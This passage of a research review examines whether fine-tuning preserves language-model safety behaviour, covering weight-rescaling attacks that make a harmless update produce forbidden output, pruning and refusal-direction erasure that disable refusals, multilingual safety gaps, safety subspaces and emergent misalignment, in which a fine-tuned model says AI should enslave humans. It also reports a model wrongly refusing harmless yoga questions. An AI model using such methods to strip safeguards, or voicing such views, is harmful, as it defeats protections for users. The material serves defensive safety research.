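| (10, 0.1) | (9.999, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the safety requirement is that f(2) stay above 1. Both models start with f(2) = 2. After the same training step on the same example, one has f(2) = 1.96 and the other has f(2) = 0.

Multiplying out the new weights shows where the difference comes from:

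w₁′w₂′ = w₁w₂ − 0.01(w₁² + w₂²) + 0.0001w₁w₂

The model's behaviour depends only on the product w₁w₂, which is 1 for both pairs of weights. The effect of the update also depends on w₁² + w₂², which measurements of inputs and outputs cannot reveal. This sum is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

Larger networks have the same freedom. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that rescaling the weights into and out of such a unit can leave the network's function unchanged, but that gradient descent behaves differently on the rescaled network and tends to perform poorly when the two sets of weights are very unequal.

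*Path-SGD* (2015) introduces an update rule that avoids this particular problem because its result does not depend on such rescaling. In the two-weight model, the rule divides the step for each weight by the square of the other weight. The pair (10, 0.1) then moves to (9.9, 0.099), and the product is 0.98, the same as when starting from (1, 1). Whether training interferes with safety behaviour therefore depends on both the weights and the update rule.

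*Hair-Trigger Alignment* extends the two-weight example to matrices. In a network with two linear layers, W₂W₁x, one can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A without changing the function, because A⁻¹ and A cancel. But under mild conditions one can choose A so that one gradient step on a given harmless dataset produces a chosen forbidden output. This is also why black-box tests of the old model cannot certify the update. The paper therefore distinguishes static alignment from robust alignment. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of a specified set of undesirable responses, and robustly aligned for a dataset V if this remains true after one gradient step on V, whatever the step size. Robust alignment is a modest goal compared with the five versions above, since it covers only one dataset and one step.

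The same issue arises when a developer updates a model repeatedly. An update could move a model from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) without changing any output, and the next routine update would then destroy its safety behaviour. Similarly, in the altered machine from the previous section, Alice's *flip* did not change what Bob saw, but it changed what his next *press* would do. Step consistency, one of Rushby's unwinding conditions, rules this out. The equivalent for models is that two sets of weights may count as alike only if they give the same safety outputs now and continue to do so after any further update. A guarantee for one update from θ does not ensure this, so the developer needs either a new guarantee for the update from each new set of weights or a condition that covers every set later updates can reach.

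A guarantee based on keeping the new weights close to the old ones has the same dependence. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an update moves the weights by at most a distance r, the safety loss rises by at most L × r, where L measures how sensitive the safety loss is to small changes near the old weights. In the two-weight example, the output is about seven times as sensitive at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so the same distance gives a much weaker guarantee there.

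### When capability and safety prompts overlap

So far, the capability data and the safety domain could have covered different topics. Chemistry is a harder case because the two overlap. A model for chemistry students should explain which cleaning products people must never mix, but the same answer could help someone who wants to produce toxic gas. If the prompt is in S, requiring identical behaviour rules out any change to the response, even if the update is meant to improve it.

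Suppose the old model answers such a question 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, while training on the chemistry data would raise that rate to 90%. The two rates are 0.8 apart, so the new model's distance from the old rate plus its distance from the chemistry target must be at least 0.8. If a safety requirement limits the change to 0.05, the new model will miss the chemistry target by at least 0.75. This bound follows from arithmetic on a single prompt, so it holds for any architecture or training method.

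Chen and colleagues give a theory of how such conflicts add up over a dataset. They study fine-tuning that minimises the loss on the new task plus λ times the loss on a set of safety examples. The capability gap, G, is the amount by which the resulting task loss exceeds the lowest possible one. Their bound is

G ≤ λ Σ q(x) KL(safety target for x ‖ task target for x)

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets, called the context overlap. The factor q(x) is the share of the safety data with prompt x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

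In the chemistry example, suppose the response is a refusal with probability 0.9 in the safety data and 0.1 in the task data. The divergence is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76. If such prompts make up 2% of the safety data and λ is 1, the capability gap is at most 0.035. Increasing λ protects safety better but loosens this bound. If the task data contain no refusals, the divergence is infinite and the bound places no limit on the gap.

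With no overlap the bound is zero, so the model can in principle learn the task perfectly without giving up any safety. This assumes that the model can represent the required outputs for both kinds of prompt at once and that training finds the best solution. These are strong assumptions, and real fine-tuning guarantees neither. School arithmetic shares no prompts with requests for help with a crime, yet arithmetic training raised harmful compliance in one of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. Contradictory targets cannot explain that result, so the cause must lie in how training changes weights that the model uses for both kinds of prompt. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the loss of capability, so a large overlap does not by itself prove that the loss will be large.

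The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit the theory but do not test refusals. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers mostly about reasoning and summarising, and treated Orca as the safety data. Then they fine-tuned the model on other datasets while penalising any loss on Orca. The capability gap was smallest after training on code changes, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, and larger after training on Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's.

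*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reaches a more optimistic result for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. The paper proves a bound on how far safety can drift when training penalises departures from the old model, and shows that safety does not degrade if reward and safety are statistically independent. Independence is plausible for arithmetic, where a correct sum is no more dangerous than a wrong one, but much less plausible for the question about cleaning products, where the correct answer is the one that could do harm.

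A developer who wants a chemistry model therefore has to decide what the guarantee should protect. They could remove ambiguous questions from S and keep only requests that the model should refuse in every context. They could instead keep the ambiguous questions in S under the no-loss requirement and define harm so that ordinary safety advice doesn't count. They could also borrow endorsement from computer security and let chemistry examples affect responses in S only after a trusted reviewer has approved them. Each option makes the update possible by moving part of the safety judgement from the formula to the choice of prompts, the definition of harm or the review.

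## Whether unchanged safety behaviour would be enough

Suppose a developer has proved that an update leaves the model's responses to every prompt in the safety domain S exactly as they were. It is tempting to conclude that the updated model is as safe as the old one, but that conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The update does not change the model's responses to prompts in S.
2. On prompts outside S, the updated model does no more harm than the old one did.
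3. Other safety mechanisms, such as a separate classifier, work as well as before.
4. Responses that were safe in the model's old use are also safe in its new use.
5. The definition of harm that the developer used to choose S and compare responses captures the harm that matters.

Noninterference establishes only the first. Each of the others can be false while the first is true.

### A newly learned language

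Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in English but cannot read Swahili, so it gives a muddled reply to a Swahili request for help with a burglary. A developer then fine-tunes it on harmless Swahili conversations. The model still refuses every English request it refused before, but it now understands the Swahili request and may help with the burglary.

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt described the underlying problem, which they called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages (those with plentiful text) but only 20% in low-resource ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures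 Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

Poor comprehension can hide this gap. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests in seven languages, each with a link to an English web page that would help with the task. The four smallest models could state the aim of 99.2% of the English requests, but of only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. After opening the page, they gave harmful answers less often in those four languages than in English (52.7% against 64.3%). But refusals stayed near 25% of responses, while unusable replies rose from 8.2% in English to 22.0% in the other four languages.

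With requests for copyrighted text excluded, the models' answers to the requests they understood were about as harmful as their answers to the same requests in English (71.0% against 67.9%). The drop in harmfulness came from requests they did not understand (53.7% against 63.8%). Better comprehension could therefore raise harm without removing any refusals. This comparison is between languages, though, so it doesn't show what happens when a model learns one.

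In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages that the models already supported, then fine-tuned six small models on each version. After training in Portuguese, Google's Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English generally fell after training in other languages, so tests in English alone could have suggested that the model had become safer.

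Better comprehension may explain part of this, since the models usually started with lower compliance in other languages than in English. But Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in harmful compliance and changes in general capability, so the training may simply have weakened refusals.

The obvious remedy is to add Swahili prompts to S, but requiring identical behaviour would then force the model to keep giving muddled replies to them. The no-loss requirement is more suitable because it permits clear refusals but not additional harmful answers, though it has to count harmful answers rather than refusals. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful Swahili requests, the old model refuses 5, complies with 10 and misunderstands 85, while the updated model refuses 40 and complies with 60. A limit on lost refusals, such as the one Liu and colleagues use, would treat this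 update as an improvement even though harmful answers rose from 10 to 60.

*BYOL* (2026), which adapts models to new languages, finds that merging helps preserve the original model's behaviour on English tests of bias and toxicity. It adds that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

### A frozen classifier

A classifier with frozen weights can still become less reliable, as Llama Guard did with single-letter answers, because the updated chat model produces different text for it to classify. Suppose the classifier misses 2% of harmful responses in English and 30% in Swahili. If 1% of the chat model's harmful responses are in Swahili, the classifier misses about 2.3% overall. If an update raises that share to 40%, the classifier misses 13.2%.

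Aziz and colleagues show how such misses can arise, although they studied a signal inside the chat model rather than a separate classifier. They built a harmfulness score from the model's internal activations in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, the score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but all the scores were lower, so fewer harmful prompts reached the range in which the model usually refuses. Similarly, an alarm that sounds above 0.5 works if harmful prompts score about 0.8 and harmless ones 0.2, but it misses almost all the harmful prompts if the scores fall to 0.4 and 0.1.

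Resetting the threshold with a few examples from the new language helped one of the three models, Llama. Qwen and Gemma improved with a threshold set on high-resource languages alone. Repairs may therefore take little work, but somebody has to measure the errors first. *BYOL* suggests building separate guard models for individual languages or small language families.

A guarantee about the chat model extends to the whole system under some versions of noninterference but not others. If the chat model's responses to a prompt have exactly the same probabilities as before, a fixed classifier blocks the same share of them and users see no difference. If the probabilities change by at most ε, the change users see is also at most ε.

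An updated model can meet the no-loss requirement while the system that includes it does not. Suppose an update reduces the model's harmful responses to a prompt from 10% to 8%. If the classifier blocked 95% of the old harmful responses but blocks only half of the new ones, the share of all responses that are harmful and reach users rises from 0.5% to 4%. The developer therefore has to apply the no-loss requirement to the output of the whole system.

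### Changes the developer wants

Keeping a model's old safety behaviour could cause harm when the model is put to a new use. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model for its pharmacists. The general model refuses to say at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous, because the person asking might intend self-harm. But a pharmacist may need the figure to treat an overdose, and a refusal could delay treatment.

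The hospital could make an explicit exception, as declassification does for secrets. It could divide S into K, the prompts where behaviour must still be identical, and C, the prompts where responses may change. For C it would set a medical standard, such as giving the correct dose and warning in at least 99% of answers. Noninterference cannot show that the model meets this standard, but it remains useful for K, since training a model to discuss dangerous doses might also weaken its refusals to help poison someone.

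The hospital should define C before training. Otherwise it could afterwards describe any unwanted change as intended. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* similarly holds that changes to a system's behavioural requirements need authorisation and an evaluation of their effects.

A pharmacist and a person in crisis may type exactly the same question. To treat them differently, the system has to add information to the prompt, such as whether the user has logged in as a pharmacist. The question with that information can go in C and the question without it in K. Safety then depends partly on the login system.

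### Harm measured by proxy

People do not agree on a definition of harm that a computer could apply, so developers rely on proxies such as the refusal rate or another model's judgement. Nawal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score responses for harmfulness on a five-point scale. For each of three languages, one native-speaking graduate student independently scored 400 responses. These scores exactly matched GPT-4o's for 85% of the responses in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. No native speakers checked the scores in the other four languages.

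Test prompts are also a proxy. According to *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), earlier evidence that safety training carries over between languages relied heavily on literal translations. The paper tests four low-resource African languages with both literal translations and culturally local expressions of harm. It finds that the supposedly universal internal signal for refusal fails on the local expressions.

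An imperfect proxy weakens any guarantee based on it. Let h be the true probability of a harmful response before the update and m the proxy's estimate, with h′ and m′ the values afterwards. If each estimate is wrong by at most γ, and the update raises the estimate by at most ε, then

h′ − h ≤ (m′ + γ) − (m − γ) ≤ ε + 2γ

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the true probability of harm could rise by 21 percentage points even though the proxy rises by only one. A developer who measured γ on the old model's responses cannot assume that it holds for the new model's responses.

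The strictest requirement, identical behaviour, avoids this problem. If every response to a prompt is exactly as likely as before, so is a harmful response, under any definition of harm that depends only on the prompt and the response. The developer then needs a proxy for harm only when choosing S. However, this requirement also rules out improvements to responses in S.

### Preservation and adequacy

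Noninterference is still useful despite these cases, because a developer has two separate obligations. One is preservation, which means that the updated model behaves on S as the old one did, or at least no less safely. The other is adequacy, which means that the whole updated system is safe enough, given what it can now do, who uses it and what other safeguards it has.

The model that learned Swahili may meet the first obligation and fail the second. The hospital's model may fail the first and meet the second, because its answers about doses differ from the old behaviour for good reason. If the old model complied with too many harmful requests, preserving its behaviour preserves that fault.

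Preservation still reduces the work needed to establish adequacy. Let u(x) be the share of requests that consist of prompt x before the update, and h(x) the probability of a harmful response to it. Let u′(x) and h′(x) be the values afterwards. If behaviour on S is identical, the overall rate of harmful responses changes by

Σ (x in S) [u′(x) − u(x)] h(x) + Σ (x outside S) [u′(x)h′(x) − u(x)h(x)]

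The first sum contains no h′, so the developer doesn't need to test those responses again and only has to check whether users now send a different mix of prompts. New tests can focus on prompts outside S, such as those in Swahili. The formula treats all harmful responses as equally serious and leaves out any separate classifier.

### Change control plans for medical devices

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that, without guarantees in advance, satisfying regulators requires completely re-evaluating safety-critical models after an update. Medical-device regulators already allow a less burdensome approach, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes with the device, and can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

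*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for devices that use AI. It recommends a three-part plan, which the 2025 edition keeps. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that this document covers principles for regulators and the main elements of manufacturers' plans.

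One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The table applies the same three parts to the Swahili update.

| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | Swahili update |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain on more data to reduce false alarms | Fine-tune on Swahili conversations |
| Modification protocol | Show that false alarms fall and that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's | Show that responses to English safety prompts are unchanged, and set limits for harmful Swahili answers and for the classifier's misses |
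| Impact assessment | Weigh the benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | Weigh the benefit to Swahili speakers against the risk of harmful answers in Swahili |

The FDA recommends testing both the features that the manufacturer means to change and those that the change might affect by accident. A noninterference proof could replace some of the tests for accidental effects. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing only with the previous version would let small losses build up: ten updates that each lowered sensitivity by one percentage point would leave the monitor's sensitivity ten points lower. If a modification fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the modification does not go ahead.

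In one scenario, the retrained monitor has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions. A company would also need a new submission to offer patients skin-lesion software designed for healthcare providers, because the new users would bring new risks even though the software would analyse images as before. When it reviews a new submission, the FDA intends to concentrate on what has changed most, and does not plan to review again the changes made under an approved plan.

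Language models are harder to fit into such a plan. For devices, the FDA can cite a standard definition of harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and the monitor has one task with measurable error rates. The guidance also recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific modifications, but a general language model may gain abilities that nobody listed. In the monitor scenario, the manufacturer happens to notice the new ability during testing. A language-model developer would have to search for new abilities, and a proof that behaviour on S is unchanged doesn't show where to look.

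## Whether safety behaviour occupies a separable part of the weights

On the original two-bit machine, Alice could not interfere with Bob because his output depended only on a memory location that her commands never changed. Parameter isolation copies this design: the developer confines a capability update to some of the weights and leaves alone the ones responsible for safety behaviour. That works only if the model has such weights. Researchers who call safety "localised" may mean any of three claims:

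- Damage: changing a few weights can destroy safety behaviour.
- Dependence: safety behaviour depends only on a few weights.
- Exclusive use: the model uses those weights for nothing else.

A toy model with three weights shows how these can differ. Weight r processes the request, s turns the result into a refusal, and t turns it into an answer. The refusal has strength rs and the answer has strength rt. All three weights start at 1, and the model refuses when rs is at least 0.8. Setting s to 0 stops all refusals and leaves answers unchanged, so the damage claim is true, and s serves only safety.

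If the developer freezes s and trains the answer towards 0.5, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, one step of gradient descent moves both r and t to 0.75. The refusal strength falls to 0.75 and the model stops refusing, although s has not changed, because refusals also depend on r. Adding r to the protected set makes the dependence claim true but exclusive use false, because answers need r too.

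Parameter isolation requires that the frozen weights alone determine the model's response to every prompt in the safety domain, so that changing the other weights cannot alter those responses. How much freezing limits new learning depends on whether the frozen weights are used only for safety behaviour. With r and s frozen, the toy model can still learn the answer 0.5 by changing t, but it could not learn a skill that required it to read requests differently.

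### Removing weights

The best-known evidence for localisation comes from pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusals and for little else. One of their scores for a weight w was

| w × ∂L/∂w |

which estimates how much the loss L would change if w were zero. They computed it once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary Alpaca instructions. They then removed weights that ranked high on the first list but not on the second.

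Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7B model raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. But random guessing would score about 0.375 on those tests, so a model at 0.5 has lost over a third of the intact model's advantage over guessing.

A second method preserved skills better. It treats each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, called ranks. It finds those that matter for refusals, subtracts any part that also matters for ordinary instructions, and removes what is left. Removing six of 4,096 ranks in this way made the model comply with 71% of harmful requests in normal use and 97% when an attacker added an optimised suffix, while accuracy was still 0.58.

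These results establish the damage claim for Llama-2. They also give some support to exclusive use, but only because of the subtraction. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without the subtraction, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing the single most important safety rank reduced it to 0.38. The weights that matter most for refusing therefore also matter for producing language. This makes sense because a model has to process the meaning of a request for help with fraud before it can refuse it.

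Neither experiment tests dependence, because removing s from the toy model would give no information about r. Wei and colleagues tested it separately by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuning the rest on Alpaca. With ten training examples, freezing 67% of all weights lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100, it lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. They also found that removing the weights with the lowest safety scores made the 7B model slightly harder to attack through its decoding settings, so even those weights had some influence on safety.

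### A direction for refusal

Other researchers look for safety behaviour in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. At each token, a language model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and every layer adds to those numbers. A direction in the residual stream is a pattern across the whole list.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position they examined, and they kept the one that controlled refusals best on separate prompts. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, they could erase it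 from any activation x with

x′ = x − (d · x)d

Erasing the direction d made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it led to refusals even of harmless requests, such as when Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW builds the same erasure into the weights. On a standard set of harmful requests, this edit raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B reached 22.6% with its default safety instructions in the prompt and 79.9% without them. Arditi and colleagues report minimal effects on other capabilities.

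This supports the damage claim. However, the edit, though mathematically simple, alters the embedding matrix and the output matrices of every layer, so one direction in the activations does not correspond to a small group of weights that a developer could freeze.

Later work has also found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks the model cannot do. The paper also finds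 a shared core of features and others specific to each kind.

Benign fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing without erasing its refusal signal. Guo and colleagues tracked how strongly each layer of their safety-trained Llama model favoured refusing or complying with harmful requests. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. Starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights. This is evidence that refusals don't depend only on the weights that produce the refusal signal, since a developer could protect all of those weights and still lose refusals if the compliance signal became stronger.

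### Estimating a safety subspace from one example

A safety subspace is a small set of directions in weight space said to carry safety behaviour. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that gradients from safety examples lie in such a subspace, while gradients from useful tasks spread over many more directions. They also report that one example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction.

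*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a related paper with the same lead author, gives detailed measurements. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size. The 20 largest components accounted for 86% of the safety gradient's squared size in Llama-2-7B and 92% to 95% in three other models. The subspace from one general refusal overlapped with the subspace from a large batch by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is the maximum.

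One example was also enough to repair safety behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 95.5% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples. Training it for ten passes on a single refused request, "How can I bypass system security checks?", reduced this to 0%. After benign training on summarising conversations, the same repair reduced the compliance rate from 30.9% to 0% and left the summarisation score at 71.3.

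A small, simple change to the weights can restore refusals as well as destroy them. The low rank of the gradient is weaker evidence than it appears, because for any weight matrix, the gradient from one example is a sum of one rank-one term per token. A 40-token example therefore cannot produce a rank above 40, whatever its subject. The contrast with useful tasks is more informative, and Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast in a related measure of curvature.

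The choice of example mattered too. Three general refusals each brought a damaged Llama-2-7B from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%, and a refusal to give tailored financial advice left it at 15.2%. This suggests that refusals don't all push the weights in the same direction. Even a correctly estimated subspace may be hard to avoid. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can drift into it from outside.

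### A direct test of the safety subspace

Several defences assume that some components of a model's weights serve only safety. Gu, Wang and Mao describe components that "only contribute to safety" in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*. *LSSF* (2026) concludes that its safety components are independent of the direction for general capabilities. *LoX* (2025) defines the safety subspace by the largest components of the alignment update, which is the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its pretrained base.

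Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested subspaces of this kind in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they applied SVD to the alignment update and took its k leading directions as the columns of a matrix U. This let them split any later fine-tuning update Δ into two parts:

parallel part = UUᵀΔ
orthogonal part = Δ − UUᵀΔ

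The parallel part lies inside the candidate safety subspace and the orthogonal part outside it. The controls used the same split, but with randomly chosen directions from the same SVD and with directions from a random matrix.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA and on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails, then kept only the parallel part of each update. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have carried much of the harmful learning and little of the mathematics. The table shows the results for keeping a quarter of the directions, with the random quarter drawn from the same SVD. Maths is accuracy on school arithmetic, and harm is GPT-4o-mini's average rating of answers to harmful requests, from 1 to 5.

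| Model | Maths, before and after full update | Maths, leading quarter | Maths, random quarter | Harm, before and after full update | Harm, leading quarter | Harm, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61, 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
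| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The leading directions accounted for no more of either update's squared size than random directions did, but they affected behaviour more. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify both useful and harmful learning, and are simply the directions along which a model changes most readily.

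The two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the leading directions differed from random directions more clearly for harmful learning than for maths. In Llama-2-7B, for example, they accounted for 36% of the rise in harm, against 10% for random directions, and 40% of the gain in maths, against 30%. The maths gains in these three models were only 7 to 11 points, so rounding and chance could explain much of the contrast. The leading directions may still be somewhat more important for safety than for maths.

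The second experiment more closely resembled a defence. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture with 20% harmful data, then kept only the orthogonal part of the update. As they removed more directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the leading directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. They also report results for the same mixture with only a quarter of the directions kept. In Llama-2-7B, maths accuracy was 0.23 and harmfulness 1.91 whether that quarter was leading or random. In Qwen2.5-7B, maths accuracy was 0.75 either way, but harmfulness was 1.55 with the leading quarter and 1.41 with the random one.

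Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out some other explanations in two of the Qwen models. General knowledge scores barely changed under any of the projections, and the models did not start refusing harmless requests. The pattern also held when they projected one layer at a time, and in a Llama model they trained for safety with a different method. Their tests on models fine-tuned only for safe answers were a weaker check, because those models still scored 3.41 and 3.54 for harm before any further training.

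### Overlapping subspaces

Those experiments leave open whether some other subspace is specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the leading directions of three updates: alignment, harmful fine-tuning and maths fine-tuning. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning move safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, these two updates should share it. The measure of overlap was

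overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

where the columns of Q and R are k and m perpendicular directions of length 1, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Some overlap arises by chance. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, random subspaces with 100 and 400 directions have an expected overlap of 0.1.

All three pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but alignment and harmful fine-tuning were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, harmful and maths fine-tuning were the closest pair. Part of their similarity may come from how they were trained, since both started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the model's developer had produced the alignment update with different and much longer training. The comparison also favours large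 components, so it could miss a small one specific to safety.

The last experiment compared the subspaces that activations occupied on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful material. The subspaces for the two harmful datasets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the subspace for the maths problems.

This result is compatible with the existence of a refusal direction. Two sets of points can spread across the same plane, and so overlap completely by this measure, even when their centres are far apart. Arditi and colleagues measured the distance between centres. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusals in a particular model, but deny that this reveals a subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

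They tested linear subspaces in fairly small models and chose directions by size, while Wei and colleagues chose weights by their effect on refusals and excluded those needed for other tasks. Both results can therefore be right, because a model may have a few components that serve mainly safety while much of what its safety behaviour needs is shared with other tasks.

| Evidence | Damage | Dependence | Exclusive use |
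|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, removing weights | Supports | No test | Partly supports, after subtraction |
| Wei and colleagues, freezing weights | No test | Against | No test |
| Arditi and colleagues, erasing a direction | Supports, through a simple change to many matrices | No test | Partly supports |
| Guo and colleagues, tracking the refusal signal | No test | Against | No test |
| *Safety at One Shot*, repairing with one example | Supports, in reverse | No test | Partly supports |
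| Ponkshe and colleagues, projecting updates | No test | Against, for the leading directions | Against, for the leading directions |

None of these experiments supports dependence, the claim that isolation requires. A single update that breaks refusals is enough to refute it for a given choice of frozen weights. All of this evidence comes from models that were not designed to keep safety separate.

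### Superposition

One explanation for shared weights is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022 in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is something a network represents, such as "this text is about chemistry". A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but for vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. By storing features as nearly perpendicular directions, a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions, so each weight serves many features. The features interfere slightly with one another, but this seldom matters much because most of them are absent from any given text.

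A small calculation shows what this means for an update. Let a and h be the directions for arithmetic and for harmful requests, each of length 1, and let w be a list of weights that sets how strongly the model favours answering. Its score is w · a for an arithmetic problem and w · h for a harmful request. Training on arithmetic adds a multiple of a to the weights, so w becomes w + ca, and the score for harmful requests becomes

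(w + ca) · h = w · h + c(a · h)

If the directions are perpendicular, a · h is zero and the harmful score does not change. If a · h is 0.1, raising the arithmetic score by 4 also raises the harmful score by 0.4. A request that scored −0.3 and was refused would then score 0.1 and be answered. If a · h is −0.1, the same training makes the model refuse more firmly. Superposition would therefore allow harmless data to weaken or strengthen safety behaviour, as happened in the studies of benign fine-tuning. It remains a possible explanation, because Ponkshe and colleagues measured overlap between updates and did not identify individual features.

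### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour across many unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice in response to questions unrelated to coding. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

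Researchers at OpenAI later compared activations before and after this kind of training. They found a feature, which they called a "toxic persona", that is most active on text from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model learns a general representation of a bad character in pretraining, and training on insecure code activates it.

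Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why a model trained to give bad medical advice becomes harmful in general instead of learning only that habit. They could limit the bad advice to medicine only by adding a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour on other topics. The general solution reached the same loss as the narrow one with a smaller change to the weights, and was more stable when they disturbed it. Gradient descent may therefore tend to make the model harmful in general because that is easier to learn.

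Another explanation is that the effect comes from the erosion of earlier safety training. Guo and colleagues cite Giordani (2025) for the view that narrow fine-tuning breaks safety when it interferes with dimensions that different behaviours share. All these explanations involve something common to many topics, so keeping safety prompts out of the training data would not prevent the effect.

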